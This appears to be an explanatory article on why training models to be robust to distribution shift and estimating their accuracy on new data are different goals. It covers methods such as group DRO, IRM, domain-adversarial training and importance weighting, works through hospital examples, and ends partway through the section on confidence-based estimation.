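# Why Training Robust Models and Estimating Performance Under Distribution Shift Are Different Goals

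## Distribution shift and the two questions it raises

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which people later use it. It can occur when a hospital buys a sepsis predictor trained on another hospital's records, or keeps using its own predictor through a pandemic that changes who arrives in the emergency room. Models often perform worse after such a shift. Research on robustness training aims to build models that still perform well, while research on performance estimation aims to determine how well a finished model will perform on the new data. The two fields share a vocabulary and many datasets, so it is easy to mistake progress in one for progress in the other.

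### What a held-out score measures

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. Here x will usually be a patient's record and the label a diagnosis, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". Training adjusts the numbers inside f so that its outputs match the known labels of past patients as closely as possible. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the output f(x) is when the true label is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Other losses penalize high-confidence mistakes more than low-confidence ones.

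The risk of a model is its average loss over a whole population. For a population Q,

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where E_Q stands for the average over all the patients in Q, with their true labels. Under the 0-or-1 loss the risk is simply the error rate, so a model with a risk of 0.10 is right on 90% of patients.

Nobody has labels for a whole population, so developers estimate the risk from a sample. The training patients are a bad sample because a model that had memorised their charts would score perfectly and could still fail on everyone else. Developers therefore set some labelled patients aside before training and test the model on them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The score is the average loss over the N held-out patients. If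 those patients are independent draws from the source distribution P, the average converges to R_P(f) as N grows.

That applies only to P. At a hospital with distribution Q, we want to know R_Q(f), and more held-out patients from P only make the estimate of R_P(f) more precise. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states that the held-out estimate is no longer valid under a shift. One common failure can occur without any change in medicine. A model's errors usually cluster in certain kinds of patient, and if those patients are more common at the new site, the target risk can be much higher than the test error suggests, as Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution*.

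How much performance drops varies a good deal. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the loss with 100 consecutive intensive-care patients, 11 of whom have sepsis. A model built on records from 2008–2010 and applied in 2017–2019 misses one more of the 11 than it would have in its own period, and raises seven more false alarms among the other 89. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, cite a worse case, a commercial sepsis model whose AUROC was only 0.63 when outsiders tested it in several US hospitals, far below the figure its maker had quoted. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.) It can also matter which kind of hospital a model moves from. In *Detecting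 and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found that, in seven Toronto hospitals, models predicting deaths in hospital transferred from academic hospitals to community ones but not the reverse.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to break down a population of patient records and diagnoses. The first is P(x) times P(y | x), where P(x) is how common each kind of record is and P(y | x) is how likely the disease is given the record. The second is P(y) times P(x | y), where P(y) is how common the disease is and P(x | y) is how common each kind of record is among sick or healthy people. The standard kinds of shift come from letting one of these factors change.

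Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from P(x) to Q(x), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on a younger cohort, while doctors diagnose by the same logic as before.

Under label shift, the labels change in frequency, so Q(y) differs from P(y), but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August on chest X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% have pneumonia. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift differs from covariate shift, under which the probability of each label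 given the input stays the same. If the only input were whether a patient has a cough, an epidemic would sharply raise the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia.

Concept shift is a change in the probability of the label given the input. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of the change from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, which redefined sepsis by replacing markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction. The same chart can have different labels under the two definitions, even though the patient has not changed. An epidemic also changes the probability of disease given the record, so it technically fits the definition of concept shift. It is classed as label shift because the new prevalence accounts for the whole change, whereas a redefinition can change the labels in almost any pattern.

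Real shifts often combine several types, and Butler and colleagues think this is usual in healthcare. The types are also hard to tell apart from the inputs alone. In one of their invented cases, a team notices that two hospitals have different input data, applies a standard correction for covariate shift, and gets almost no improvement. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each, and the team should have recalibrated the measurements instead.

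### Which model, and how good is this one

Write Q for the target distribution. Robustness training is a search for a model:

which f makes R_Q(f) low?

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the goal of training a robust model as a minimisation, f* = argmin_f R_Q(f), where the unknown is the model f. A method for this takes labelled source data, perhaps from several hospitals, and any available target data, and returns a trained model. Researchers score the method by that model's error on labelled target cases held out of training, and usually compare it with the error of a model from ordinary training.

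Performance estimation starts from a model that somebody has already chosen:

for this f, what is R_Q(f)?

When estimating performance, f is fixed and the unknown is how well it performs on the target distribution. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, compare the evaluator to a third-party reviewer, who cannot retrain the product under review. Ulichney and Coston treat f as a black box, so it could be a deep network or a language model that produces scores. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup in *ODP-Bench*. The method takes the trained model, a labelled validation set that usually comes from the source, and unlabelled target cases, and it returns an estimate of performance. The, smaller the gap between that estimate and the true performance, the better the method. If a model's true error is 40%, an estimate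 of 40% is perfect, even though the model may be poor.

Some methods return only a score that should rise and fall with performance. *ODP-Bench* grades these methods by how well their scores correlate with true performance across many models or datasets. This is a weaker achievement than estimating performance itself, because a hospital could use such a score to rank models correctly and still not know whether any of them is good enough to use.

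Researchers who work on estimation tend to distinguish it explicitly from improving the model. Garg and colleagues state that they aim to estimate a given classifier's target accuracy, not to improve it. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) lists estimating a model's performance, explaining why it changed and improving the model as separate tasks, even though it handles all three in a single framework. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the day-to-day monitoring of deployed models in the software industry, phrases the estimation problem as "How well is the model performing right now". It warns that detecting a shift does not answer this question, because a failed database operation that blanks a whole group of inputs might do little harm, while a short delay in updating another input may do a lot.

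### Two models and two hospitals

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates the difference. A hospital group has two models for the same diagnosis. Patients are either easy, with a textbook presentation, or hard. Model F is right on 95% of easy patients and 70% of hard ones. Model G is right on 88% of easy patients and 80% of hard ones. At the source hospital 80% of patients are easy, so F's accuracy there is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At the target hospital only 40% are easy.

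| | Accuracy of F | Accuracy of G |
|---|---|---|
| Source hospital (80% easy) | 90% | 86.4% |
| Target hospital (40% easy) | 80% | 83.2% |

We answer the robustness question by comparing the models along the bottom row, where G is better. We answer the estimation question from the cell for the model the hospital is using, which is 80% for F or 83.2% for G. F's held-out score of 90% answers neither question, because it is correct for the source hospital but ten points too high for the target. An analyst can correctly report 80% for F while the hospital is still using the worse model. A developer can deliver the better model, G, but overstate its accuracy at the target hospital by 3.2 points if the brochure quotes its source accuracy of 86.4%.

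F is more accurate when more than about 59% of patients are easy, and G is more accurate below that, so the better choice depends on the hospital's mix of patients. This calculation assumes that the mix can change but the accuracy within each group stays the same, which is reasonable under covariate shift if the record shows who is easy and who is hard. A new definition of the disease, however, could change the 95% and 70% accuracies themselves.

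### What the target hospital can supply

Both questions are easier to answer with more information about the target. Yu and colleagues' survey groups evaluation methods by whether the target data are labelled, unlabelled or absent, and training methods can be grouped the same way.

A developer with no target data has to finish the model before knowing where it will be used. Training can rely only on variation within the source data and assumptions about what might change. At best, the developer can estimate performance across a range of possible hospitals, for example by finding the highest risk the model would have at any of them.

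At first, a hospital often has only unlabelled target data, which are records without outcomes, because outcomes take time. Subasri and colleagues note that timely labels are hard to get even for deaths, and Leest and colleagues give the example of loans, which may default only months after the lender's decision. Unlabelled records can help with either question. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* added 1,500 of them, from 2017–2019, to the labelled training records. In the F and G example, unlabelled records alone could show that only 40% of the new patients are easy, and the 80% figure for F would follow if its accuracy within each group stayed the same. The records cannot confirm that it does, and without some assumption about the shift, they may not be enough to determine the answer.

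*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The alert counts alone do not show whether the hospitals had more sepsis or the model was making more mistakes.

Labelled target data remove that doubt, but answering the two questions takes very different amounts of them. Tranchellini and colleagues consider up to 8,000 intensive-care stays a small amount of training data. One of their networks, trained on American patients, reached an AUROC of 0.676 on Swiss patients. The same kind of network trained only on Swiss patients reached 0.567 with 5% of the Swiss training data and 0.748 with all of it.

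Measuring accuracy takes far fewer diagnoses. Suppose the target hospital picks 400 of its patients at random, establishes their true diagnoses and finds that F is right on 320 of them, or 80%. For scores that are either right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of cases. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.1% to 83.9%. The held-out figure of 90% is far outside it. The hospital can therefore detect the ten-point error with 400 diagnoses, without knowing what kind of shift took place.

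This calculation assumes a large enough sample of independent cases, drawn fairly from the target. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type below a few hundred cases, so 400 is not a large sample. Hospital data often are not a fair draw because, as Ulichney and Coston stress, many outcomes are discovered only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. When test items come in related groups, the true standard error can be much larger than the figure calculated by assuming independence. Miller found it was up to three times as large on language-model tests. An uncommon disease also leaves fewer cases for estimating the detection rate. If 11% of the 400 patients have sepsis, only 44 cases show how often the model catches it, and a detection rate of 80% would have a margin of about 12 points either way.

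The same 400 patients are much less useful for choosing between F and G, whose true gap is 3.2 points. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated within each group of patients, the 95% margin of error on the measured gap is about 5.3 points, and the hospital would need about 1,100 labelled patients to reduce it to 3.2. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that only patients on whom one model is right and the other wrong carry information about which is better. The number of labels needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks. Shared mistakes reduce the margin, and if the mistakes of F and G overlapped as much as their accuracies allow, it would fall to about 2.9 points and 400 patients would be barely enough.

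## How models are trained to withstand a shift

Developers rarely have 1,100 labelled patients from the hospital where their model will be used. Most robustness training therefore relies on an assumption about how the target may differ from the source. One family of methods defines a set of possible targets and trains for the one where the model performs worst. Another uses unlabelled target records to train the model to represent the two populations similarly. A third looks for relationships that hold in every population, and a fourth widens the range of the training data.

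All four depart from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training. ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

f_ERM = argmin_f (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

ERM weights every patient equally, so if 80% of the source patients are easy, they get 80% of the weight and ERM prefers a model like F. ERM is a strong baseline, and Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) note in *Finding lost DG* that the specialised methods often fail to beat it when it is well tuned.

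### Preparing for the worst target in a set

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from an uncertainty set U, the set of target distributions that the developer treats as possible, and solves

min_f max_{Q in U} R_Q(f).

For each candidate model, the inner maximum is its risk on the target where it does worst. Taking the outer minimum selects the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

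The result depends heavily on U. One choice is every distribution within some distance of the source. Group DRO uses a smaller set, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to apply it to large neural networks. The developer divides the training data into groups, and U contains every possible mixture of them. A model's risk on a mixture is a weighted average of its risks on the groups, and an average cannot exceed its largest component. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the model's worst group, and the problem reduces to

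min_f max_g R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the risk on group g. In the example of the two hospitals, the groups are easy and hard patients. F's worst-group accuracy is 70% and G's is 80%, so group DRO chooses G, whereas ERM would choose F.

To train a network this way, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model can make a prediction for a new patient without one.

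Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Group DRO initially scored the same on that task. The network was large enough to classify nearly every training image correctly, so its worst-group training loss was already close to zero and group DRO had little left to minimize. Stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on the birds and 88.3% on the celebrities, while its average accuracy was three to four points below that of ordinary ERM.

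Group DRO guarantees a minimum accuracy. If G's accuracy within each group stays the same from hospital to hospital, G is right on at least 80% of patients at any hospital in the set, while F's guaranteed minimum is lower. G's accuracy at a particular hospital could still be anywhere from 80%, if every patient is hard, to 88%, if every patient is easy. Training cannot narrow that range because it doesn't take the hospital's mix of patients as an input.

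The floor also has to be measured on held-out patients. In one Waterbirds run, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a difference of 1.0 point for the largest group. The floor does not apply if the target lies outside the set, for example because it uses a new definition of the disease.

### Adapting to unlabelled target records

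When the target hospital can supply records without outcomes, the developer can train the model for that hospital. One way is to give more weight to source patients who resemble the target hospital's patients, which estimation methods also do. Domain-adversarial training instead changes the model's internal features. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced this method. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended the experiments and connected the method to an earlier theory.

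The network has three parts. A feature extractor M turns a record x into a list of numbers M(x), and a label predictor h turns those numbers into a diagnosis, so the finished model is f(x) = h(M(x)). The third part, the domain classifier D, works only during training. It takes M(x) and returns a probability that the record came from the source. In notation close to that of *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), with P for the source and Q for the target, the full objective is

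min_{M,h} max_D  E_P[ ℓ(h(M(x)), y) ] + λ { E_P[ log D(M(x)) ] + E_Q[ log(1 − D(M(x))) ] }.

The first term is the ordinary diagnostic loss, which covers only source patients because only they have labels. The part in braces is large when D can distinguish the two hospitals. Training adjusts D to increase it and M to decrease it. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the best D can do is output ½ for every patient, and the part in braces reaches its minimum of −2 log 2, or about −1.39. The number λ sets the weight of this matching relative to diagnosis.

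A gradient reversal layer between M and D lets an ordinary training algorithm make both adjustments at once. The layer passes the features forward unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient, which determines how each part of the network changes, by −λ. The update that makes D better at distinguishing the hospitals therefore pushes M towards features that make this harder.

The theory behind the method is an upper bound on target risk. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it is

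target risk ≤ source risk + distance between the two sets of inputs + β.

The distance depends on how well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. The last term, β, is at least as large as the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. Training reduces the source risk and the distance, which can both be estimated from the available data, but calculating β would require target labels.

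Matching the features can even raise β. Suppose 10% of patients at the source hospital and 40% at the target have the disease, and training has made the features identically distributed at the two hospitals. Any classifier that uses those features must flag the same share of patients at both. If it flags 10%, it may be perfect at the source, but it misses the disease in at least 30 of every 100 target patients. If it flags 40%, at least 30 of every 100 source patients are false alarms. Whatever share it flags, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 30 percentage points. The developer would see only a low diagnostic loss and a domain classifier that does no better than chance, and would see the same if the method had worked.

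Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, studied failures in models that had to work on entirely unseen domains. On Camelyon-17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, a model's features became less useful at new hospitals when they were made more alike across hospitals. On a dataset of coloured digits, most methods matched the features across the training domains but not across new ones. Galstyan and colleagues conclude that matching features is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalize.

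*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) combines unlabelled target data with distributionally robust optimisation. Its uncertainty set allows for two kinds of error. First, a small sample of target records may be unrepresentative, so the features of each record can move by a distance of up to ε₁. Second, the probability of each label given the input may differ between source and target. The method fits ten estimates of this probability to random subsamples of the source data, and in place of the missing target labels it uses a weighted mixture of them, with weights that can vary within ε₂ of equal. For each target record, training moves the features in the direction that raises the loss, gives more weight to the estimates that raise it, and then updates the model to lower it.

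Despite the paper's title, every experiment used a single source. One used photographs of house numbers as the source and handwritten digits as the target, with ten unlabelled examples of each digit. The best version of the method reached 91.3%, compared with 59.6% for ERM on the source alone, 61.2% for domain-adversarial training and 66.8% for the best competitor. In harder experiments, the target was a single group that broke the pattern in the source, such as waterbirds on land.

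| Accuracy on the target group | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned with target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |

The authors used ten labelled target examples per class to choose ε₁ and ε₂ for the third row, so that result is not purely unsupervised. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the last row is a better guide for a hospital with no labels. Domain-adversarial training did worse than no adaptation on the first two datasets. Kim and colleagues say this is because matching often aligns backgrounds and other misleading cues instead of the features that matter.

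A user of such a method still does not know how accurate the model will be on the target data. The new method scored 87.3% on the birds but only 7.5% on the coloured digits, where a coin flip between the two possible labels would score 50%. In both cases training produced a model prepared for the worst case in its uncertainty set, and target labels were needed to discover that the digit model was nearly always wrong.

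### Looking for relationships that hold everywhere

Causal methods assume that only some relationships in the data will hold from one hospital to another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chain in which X₁ influences Y and Y influences X₂. For instance, X₁ might be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ the dose of a drug that doctors prescribe based on that severity. The dose predicts severity very well, but only where doctors prescribe in the same way.

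The simplest remedy is to drop the features whose mechanism may change. A developer draws a diagram of what causes what, marks the parts that could differ between hospitals, and trains on features that those parts do not affect. This requires no target data, but the developer must know the causal relationships. If the diagram is right and the remaining features are causes of Y, as X₁ is here, the best prediction of Y from those features is the same at every hospital, even if doctors prescribe differently.

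The dropped feature may have been the most useful one. In one version of the example, Y equals X₁ plus noise with a variance of 10, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. Dropping X₂ raises the mean squared error of the best prediction from 10/11, or about 0.91, to 10.

A rule that is correct in every environment can still have different risks in different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider a second environment, in which the noise in Y has a variance of 20. The best prediction from X₁ is still X₁ itself, but its mean squared error is 20. The developer has the right rule for both environments but could not use its error in one to predict its error in the other.

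Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a way to find stable relationships without a diagram. It needs labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a record of which example came from which. The model consists of a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w that uses those features. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is

min_{Φ,w} Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being an optimal classifier for Φ in every training environment.

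Suppose one country's photographs show 80% of cows in green pastures and another's show 90%. A classifier that uses the grass should rely on it to different degrees in the two countries, so no single setting is optimal in both. The relationship between an animal's shape and its label is the same in both countries. Requiring one classifier to be optimal in both therefore rules out features that detect grass and leaves those that detect shape. Because this constraint is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is large if multiplying the model's output by some number other than 1 would reduce the loss in either country.

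Invariant Risk Minimization tested its method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to say whether a digit was below five, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, nearly 17 points lower than ERM in training and almost 50 points higher in the test.

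IRM is meant to work in a wider range of environments than group DRO. Group DRO prepares a model for the worst of the training environments, which also covers mixtures of them, but a truly invariant rule should work in environments unlike any of them. The training data may not be enough to find that rule, however. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label and others have a varying one. In the linear case, IRM finds the invariant rule if there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer, it relies on features that vary. Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, where only colour varied, but a medical record could contain hundreds of features that depend on local practice, and few developers have data from hundreds of hospitals.

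For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can nearly minimize IRM's penalized objective and behave almost exactly like the invariant rule on the training data, yet make nearly the same predictions as ERM once the environment is different enough. If the misleading relationship reverses, the model's accuracy falls almost to zero. Users therefore cannot tell from a low penalty at the end of training whether their model has learned the invariant rule or will behave like ERM under a large enough shift.

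Researchers are still modifying invariant risk minimization. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on ZIN, a variant that does not require knowing where each example came from. ZIN uses auxiliary information to divide the examples into environments while it learns the features, so the developer has to trust the division as well as the rule.

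### Augmentation and broad pretraining

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. If t is a randomly chosen alteration that should not affect the label, such as a change in an image's brightness, the objective is

min_f E_P[ E_t[ ℓ(f(t(x)), y) ] ].

Data augmentation needs only source data and a list of suitable alterations, though choosing them takes some knowledge of the task. It prepares the model for changes similar to those on the list. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. Random changes in colour were essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on tissue images. Augmentation and pretraining often gave large gains over empirical risk minimisation (ERM), but no method was best everywhere, and they found no way to predict which would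 work on a given dataset.

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the most damaging small one:

min_f E_P[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here δ is a change to the input and ε is the largest size allowed. The method protects a model against tiny, deliberately chosen changes, but earlier work found that it can also make the model rely more on misleading features. A model trained this way may therefore not cope any better with data from a new hospital.

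In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) examined when this happens. They simulated data with two features, a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious one that agrees with it in only some proportion of cases. They trained a linear classifier, shifted every training example slightly in the direction most likely to cause a mistake, and trained a second classifier on the shifted data. They then compared the two classifiers on data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time.

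The result depended on how the perturbations were limited, how strong the spurious correlation was, and which feature separated the two classes better. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes better, the perturbations could reduce accuracy after the shift, whether the limit applied to their overall length or to each feature separately. Perturbations with a separate limit for each feature improved accuracy over a wide range of settings when the correlation was moderate. They also helped under a strong correlation if the core feature separated the classes better. A perturbation of this kind moves both features by the same amount, which weakens the less separable feature proportionally more, so the second classifier relies more on the other one. Standard adversarial training showed the same pattern on the simulated data. The experiments did not include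 real data, where it is hard to measure how well each feature separates the classes. This would also make it hard for a developer to use these results to predict whether adversarial training will help at a new hospital.

Broad pretraining trains a model on a very large and varied dataset before, or instead of, training it on the task itself. It has no special objective for distribution shift and no stated uncertainty set. Researchers hope the data are varied enough to include something like the target. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, did far better than earlier models on sketches and paintings of objects, which many researchers took as a sign that it could generalize to unfamiliar styles.

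*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sketches, paintings and other renditions really were unfamiliar to CLIP models. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, drawn or ambiguous, used them to build an automatic filter, and extracted 57 million natural images from the web data. They then trained one CLIP model on those natural images and another on a random web sample of the same size. On cleaned-up tests with natural images, the first model scored 39.7% and the second 37.0%. On tests with renditions, the first scored 17.8% and the second 39.6%. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions came from seeing renditions in training.

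That is still useful to anyone who needs to classify sketches. But it means a pretrained model's performance on a new kind of data depends on whether its training set included similar data, and a hospital that downloads the model may have no way to find out. Even if the training set did include similar data, that would only be a reason to expect good performance, not an estimate of it.

### The objection that robust models are too cautious

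The usual objection to minimax and causal models is that most shifts are mild, and preparing for severe ones needlessly lowers accuracy. Suppose between 70% and 90% of patients are easy at every hospital in the group. F is then more accurate than G at all of them, ranging from 87.5% to 92.5% while G ranges from 85.6% to 87.2%. Group DRO would still choose G, because its uncertainty set includes a hospital where every patient is hard.

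Defenders of DRO can reply that the problem is the choice of U. If U contains only mixtures with 70% to 90% easy patients, the worst-case accuracies are 87.5% for F and 85.6% for G, so F is the choice under the same minimax rule. Sagawa and colleagues similarly agree that a very broad set can produce overly pessimistic models, and recommend using knowledge about likely shifts to define a more realistic set. The loss in average accuracy can also be small. Across their three datasets, the early-stopped group DRO models had average accuracies one to four points below ERM's, and worst-group accuracies 12 to 47 points above ERM's best.

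Causal methods can lose much more accuracy when there is no shift, as Colored MNIST shows. A model's accuracy there should change linearly with how often colour agrees with the label. Lines drawn through the published training and test scores for ERM and IRM cross at about 66% agreement. Agreement was 80% and 90% in the two training environments, so it could fall a good deal before IRM became the better choice. But at 10% agreement, ERM is wrong five times out of six.

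A developer can compromise by giving IRM's penalty less weight, just as a DRO user can shrink the uncertainty set. Both choices depend on how large a shift to expect, which the developer cannot determine from source data alone. Data from several hospitals help more. Li and colleagues recommend training on some hospitals and testing on the others, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average risk at new hospitals if they come from the same population as those already seen. A developer deploying a model to many hospitals may reasonably prefer to minimize that average. If a failure at any one hospital would be unacceptable, the worst case matters more, but Li and colleagues warn that there is usually no unbiased estimate of it.

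## How accuracy is estimated on new data without labels

Suppose the target hospital already uses model F and wants to know how often it is right. The developer has diagnoses for source hospital patients who were not used in training, but the target hospital's records have no diagnoses. Importance weighting estimates F's accuracy from the source patients, giving more weight to those who resemble the target hospital's patients. Confidence methods instead run F on the target records and estimate its accuracy from the probabilities it outputs.

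### Reweighting the source patients

Importance weighting is easiest to derive under covariate shift. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequency of record x at the source and the target, and let r(x) be the model's average loss on patients with that record. The model does not change between hospitals, and neither does the probability of disease given x, so r(x) is the same at both. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then turns a target average into a source average:

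R_Q(f) = Σ_x q(x) r(x) = Σ_x p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] r(x) = E_P[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The last expression needs labels only from the source. With n held-out source patients, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

In the two-hospital example, easy patients make up 80% of the source and 40% of the target, so each gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Hard patients make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, so each gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Among 1,000 source patients, F is right on 760 of the 800 easy ones and 140 of the 200 hard ones. The weighted accuracy is (0.5 × 760 + 3 × 140)/1,000 = 80%, which is F's true accuracy at the target.

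Under label shift the weights depend on the diagnosis instead, with w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Nobody has counted the sick patients at the target, but the developer can work out their share, q, from how many patients the model flags. Sick people's records look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy people's. The model's detection rate and false-alarm rate therefore stay the same too, and

share flagged = detection rate × q + false-alarm rate × (1 − q).

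If a model detects 80% of cases, raises false alarms on 5% of healthy patients and flags 20% of target patients, then the estimated prevalence among target patients is q = (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 20%. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that this calculation is unstable when the detection and false-alarm rates are close, because the denominator is then near zero. The developer also has to choose between the two kinds of weights, and unlabelled records may not show which is right.

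Both kinds become unreliable when the source has few patients of a type that is common at the target. Suppose hard patients made up only 1% of the source but still 60% of the target. The 10 hard patients among 1,000 would each have a weight of 60, so one more mistake among them would lower the estimate by six points. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of this problem. With the original weights of 0.5 and 3, the 1,000 source patients are equivalent to 500 unweighted ones. With the new weights, they are equivalent to about 28. If the source had no hard patients, their weight would be undefined, and no number of easy patients could show how F does on hard ones.

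Developers also have to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier D to tell source records from target records, as domain-adversarial training does. If D trains on equal numbers of both, and D(x) is its estimated probability that x came from the source, then w(x) = (1 − D(x))/D(x). A source record with D(x) = 0.01 gets a weight of 99. When records contain hundreds of measurements, D has many ways to separate the hospitals, which makes a few weights very large and pushes most of the others towards zero.

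Leest and colleagues use a simple D and cap every weight at 5. A cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In the example with 10 hard patients, cutting their weight from 60 to 5 and rescaling the weights to average 1 would give an estimated accuracy of about 92%, when the true figure is 80%. Another remedy is to base the weights only on the model's confidence, by comparing how many source and target cases fall into each confidence level. Garg and colleagues found in a simulation that the estimate depended heavily on the number of levels and the boundaries between them.

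### The same weights in training

A developer can also put the weights into a training loss:

f_w = argmin_f (1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

Training uses the same sum as before, but to choose a model. With weights of 0.5 and 3, training selects G, whose weighted accuracy is 83.2%. Estimation gives an accuracy of 80% for F without replacing it.

An error in the weights can also bias the accuracy estimate without changing which model training chooses. Suppose the developer believes that half of the target's patients are easy, when the share is really 40%. Training still chooses G, as it would for any share below about 59%, but the estimate for F is 82.5%, which is 2.5 points too high.

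With large networks, by contrast, the weights can have little effect on training but a large effect on the estimate. Once a network fits every training example, as with group DRO on the celebrity photographs, training has little left to minimize, whatever the weights are. The network still makes mistakes on held-out patients, and weighting those mistakes differently can change the estimate a great deal. A developer who uses the weights for both training and estimation therefore still needs held-out patients for the estimate.

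### Average confidence and difference of confidences

A classifier such as F outputs a probability for each label, and its confidence is the largest of these. The classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is therefore the average confidence over the m target records:

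AC = (1/m) Σ max_j f_j(x_i).

Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes this estimate too high. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. The developer chooses the constant using labelled source cases, so the network can still be overconfident on target data.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using only the change in average confidence, which they call the difference of confidences (DoC):

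estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (source average confidence − target average confidence).

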